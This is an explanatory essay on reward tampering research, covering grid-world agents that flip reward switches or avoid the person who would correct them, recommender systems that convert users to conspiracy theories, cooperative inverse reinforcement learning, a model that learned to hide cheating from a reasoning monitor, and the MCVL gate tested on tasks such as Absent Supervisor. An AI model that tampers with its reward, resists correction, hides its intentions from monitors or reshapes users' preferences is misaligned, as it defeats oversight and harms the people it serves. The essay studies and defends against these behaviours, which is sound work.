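A riggable process becomes dangerous when an agent plans for changes to its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares agents that plan for such changes in different ways. In the paper's grid world, the intended task is to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks alone. The initial reward wrongly favours rocks, but a person corrects it if the agent walks past them. The agent can also step on two switches that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

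| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Maximises its current reward, and expects a new reward to change its later actions | Avoids the person and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Maximises its current reward, and plans as if that reward would never change | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the person, and collects diamonds after the correction |
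| Treats the intended reward as a hidden fact and trusts the person's information about it | Visits the person as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward from both tampering and correction. The third allows correction because its plans ignore what a new reward would make it do later. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common training algorithms, such as Q-learning, may produce agents of this third kind without special design. If so, an agent may have no incentive to rig its reward even when the learning process can be rigged. But the third agent can waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out to make room for diamonds.

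These conclusions depend on assumptions about the environment. For example, if people or other machines can read the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change that function to convince them that it will cooperate.

An agent may interfere with the information that goes into its reward function, even if the function itself is perfectly protected. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover part of its camera with pictures of diamonds. Freezing the reward function doesn't prevent this. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, instead of from the camera image. The agent knows that it put up the pictures, so they don't change those beliefs. Engineers then have to write a reward function that interprets the beliefs correctly, which may be difficult if a neural network stores them.

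### Changing what people want

An agent can also change the person instead of tampering with the reward, the feedback or the camera. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to describe this. The reward becomes R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, and each action can change both θ and the state of the world.

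In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob hates them at first and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings add up to a positive total by the third recommendation and reach 800 by the tenth. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each recommendation, its best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

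Freezing Bob's initial reward would prevent this, since the system would never show him the first conspiracy theory. But if engineers learn and freeze the reward when Bob already believes conspiracy theories, the best policy is to keep showing them. If Bob later loses interest, the system will try to convert him again, because the frozen reward still favors showing them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Refitting the reward every month might not help, since Bob would still want conspiracy theories if he still believed them.

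An agent with a fixed reward can also push people away from the preferences that reward was learned from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that maximises his original reward encourages him to write, and keeps doing so even though this makes his later self worse off by 10 per step. Pretraining therefore stops the agent from changing its reward function, but the agent can still change the people whom that function is supposed to represent.

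Making the agent plan only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives, because persuading someone often increases the agent's reward only later. The agent still has an incentive to use clickbait, which works in a single step. A system that plans further ahead might avoid clickbait because it erodes users' trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found drawbacks in all of them. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. All these examples are theoretical, so they show which behaviour an objective favours but not how often real systems change people in this way.

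### Making the robot want to know

A robot gains nothing by rigging its estimate of a person's reward if its own payoff is the true reward, regardless of the estimate. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game based on this idea. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter θ. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior probabilities of its possible values and see each other's actions. Both gain when the robot learns θ, so the person has a reason to teach it. The best pair of policies needs no memory beyond the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ.

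In the fenced park, the weight on a flower bed was 0 with a probability of 94% and −10 with a probability of 6%. When the fence comes down, the robot has to cross either one bed or one patch of grass. Crossing the grass has a loss of 0.83. If the robot can't ask about the flowers, it crosses the bed, with an expected loss of 0.6. If the gardener will answer truthfully, the robot can cross the grass if the flowers matter and the bed if they don't, which reduces the expected loss to 0.05. The robot should therefore ask whenever the loss from asking is less than the difference, 0.55.

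The person may also have reason to do the task imperfectly, because a perfect demonstration can mislead the robot about the reward. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with all values of θ equally likely would conclude from this that staples are much better and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

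Whether the robot asks depends on the prior. If the engineers had given the weight of −10 a probability of only 0.5%, the gardener's answer would be worth less than 0.05, and a robot that lost 0.1 by stopping to ask would drive over the flowers without asking. If they had given that weight a probability of zero, no answer could raise it.

The robot also needs a correct model of how the person behaves. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares people who just do the task with people who try to teach. In any game with a shared payoff, a robot does worse when it wrongly expects teaching than when it wrongly takes a teacher's behaviour literally. Engineers who are unsure may therefore prefer the literal interpretation, although this result alone doesn't show that it is always safer.

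A wrong model can make the robot overconfident. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that a route is harmless, and its model says that the gardener approves 90% of harmless crossings and 10% of harmful ones. After three approvals, it assigns a 99.9% probability to the route being harmless. But if a hedge hides the route and the gardener approves hidden crossings equally often whether or not they do harm, the approvals aren't evidence and the probability should still be 50%. The robot's model gives it no reason to seek out or avoid hidden routes. The designers have to supply the correct model because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the robot never observes the true reward and so can't learn that model from its data.

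Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a version with separate learning and deployment phases. The robot receives no new evidence after it is deployed, so its estimate is then as fixed as a pretrained reward. The game also assumes that θ never changes, so it doesn't cover people like Bob.

### When the reward and the policy agree on a mistake

Most engineers refit a reward model to the policy's latest behaviour instead of solving such games. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that the reward model and the policy often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. A reward model reduces everything people care about to one number, so a sound answer and a convincing fake can score the same. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

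In the park, the gardener marks down crossings that crush tulips, but can't see the damage to bulbs under bare soil in winter. After a few rounds of corrections, the robot avoids the tulips and takes the quickest route, which runs over the bulbs. The gardener likes how fast the robot crosses, so each new round of comparisons raises the reward for that route. The learned reward now predicts the gardener's choices well and the robot earns a high reward, even though it has killed the bulbs and nothing will grow there in spring.

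The survey cites two studies to support its warning about convergence on a shared blind spot. Baker and colleagues used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they included the monitor in training, the model could learn to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, repeated retraining could reduce exploitation, but the gains shrank over successive rounds. This is better evidence of diminishing returns than of a shared blind spot. Together, the studies show that such convergence is a real risk, but not that it happens often.

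### Letting the current reward choose its own evidence

Another approach is to keep learning but check each new piece of evidence first. Opryshko and colleagues do this with Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), a practical relative of Everitt and colleagues' agents that maximise their current reward. The agent observes rewards from a source that it may be able to corrupt. It fits a reward model to them, along with a value network that estimates the return from any point onwards. The engineers start both on data that contain no cheating. Each new observation consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the method handles it as follows:

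1. Compare the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, add the observation to the training data.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent. Train one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new observation, for the same number of steps.
3. Run both resulting policies from the same starting states. Score them with the current reward model and value network, which stay fixed during the comparison.
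4. Admit the observation if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.
5. Continue training the agent and the reward model on the admitted data.

The score for a run adds up the predicted rewards for n steps and uses the value network for everything after that:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

Suppose the robot's reward model correctly gives 1 for the path and −5 for the flower bed, and then a faulty sensor reports +50 for driving through it. The copy trained with this report learns to drive through the flower bed and scores −5, while the copy trained without it takes the path and scores 1, so the method rejects the report.

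The forecast in the second step has to be long enough for the policy to change. In most of the grid tasks, each copy trained for 5,000 steps. A version that compared the policy before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent cheating. By the time the policy changed, the reward model and value network had learned from the false rewards, so they scored the change favorably.

Opryshko and colleagues also proved limits on the method's errors. Suppose a policy's score differs from its true return by at most ε. The comparison can then overrate one policy by ε and underrate the other by ε, so training on an observation that passes lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. Likewise, the method never rejects an observation that would improve the true return by 2ε or more. These guarantees apply to one observation at a time, and don't limit how much many admitted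 observations could lower the true return together.

If the simulated runs are accurate and there are enough of them, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest reward error) + γⁿ × (largest value error)

With the usual settings for the grid tasks, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this bound is 15.7 times the reward error plus 0.21 times the value error. If the reward error never exceeds 0.05 and the value error never exceeds 1, ε is at most about 1, and an admitted observation can lower the true return by at most about 2. But if the reward model overestimates the flower bed's reward by 7, as in the earlier example, the bound on ε is about 110 and the guarantee is of little use.

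### Seven tasks, with and without the gate

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The last column gives the results when they froze the reward model after the initial fitting, removed the check on new observations, and kept training the policy.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Way to cheat | Frozen reward model, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
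| Box Moving | Push a box upwards | Keep pressing a button that pays 5 but moves the box down | Matched the ideal agent |
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden square | Cross it while the supervisor is away | Collapsed |
| Tomato Watering | Water dry tomatoes | Step into a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato | Cheated |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds, not rocks | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 | Matched |
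| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | Hold down a hidden button | Matched |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hit the ground hard enough to upset a sensor | Matched on average |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Run so low that a speed sensor fails | Matched |

MCVL performed about as well as the ideal agent, which trained on the true reward, in all seven tasks. But an agent with a frozen reward model and no check did so in five, so the check often made little difference. Its benefit was clearest in Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten runs with a frozen reward model did worse than the ideal agent's worst run. The comparison in Tomato Watering is less fair, because MCVL worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort, and the frozen version does not use such a model.

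In every task, Opryshko and colleagues fitted the reward model to observed rewards. Demonstrations leave much more of the reward function undetermined than observed rewards do, so an agent with a frozen reward learned by IRL might match the ideal agent less often than one whose frozen reward was fitted to observed rewards.

The check made training take 1.8 times as long for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah, where a run went from 65 minutes to 272.

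They also asked whether an occupancy penalty, which discourages a policy from visiting different situations than a reference policy, could have done the same job in the grid tasks. They looked for a penalty weight that would rank the ideal policy above both the reference policy and the cheating one. When the policies chose actions at random but favored those with higher estimated values, such a weight existed in all ten runs of Absent Supervisor and in no runs of the other three tasks. When the policies nearly always took the action with the highest estimated value, it existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the task and the type of penalty. The ideal policies often differed so much from the reference policy that a penalty strong enough to rule out cheating ruled them out too. They tested only how the penalty ranks finished policies and didn't train new policies with it.

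MCVL depends on good initial data instead. Without initial training, it cheated as much as an ordinary agent. In Box Moving, 300 initial training steps were enough to prevent cheating in every run. But if the initial data reward the wrong behaviour, the reward model will learn to assign it high reward, and the check won't prevent it.

The check can also reject evidence that would correct a mistake. Suppose the robot's reward model wrongly gives 2 for the flower bed and 1 for the path, and then a working sensor reports −5 for the flowers. The copy trained with this report learns to take the path and scores 1 under the original model, while the copy trained without it keeps driving through the flowers and scores 2, so the method rejects the correction. In Opryshko and colleagues' version of Rocks and Diamonds, the check protected an initial reward that correctly favoured diamonds. The initial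 reward favours rocks in Everitt and colleagues' version, and the same check would tend to protect that error too.
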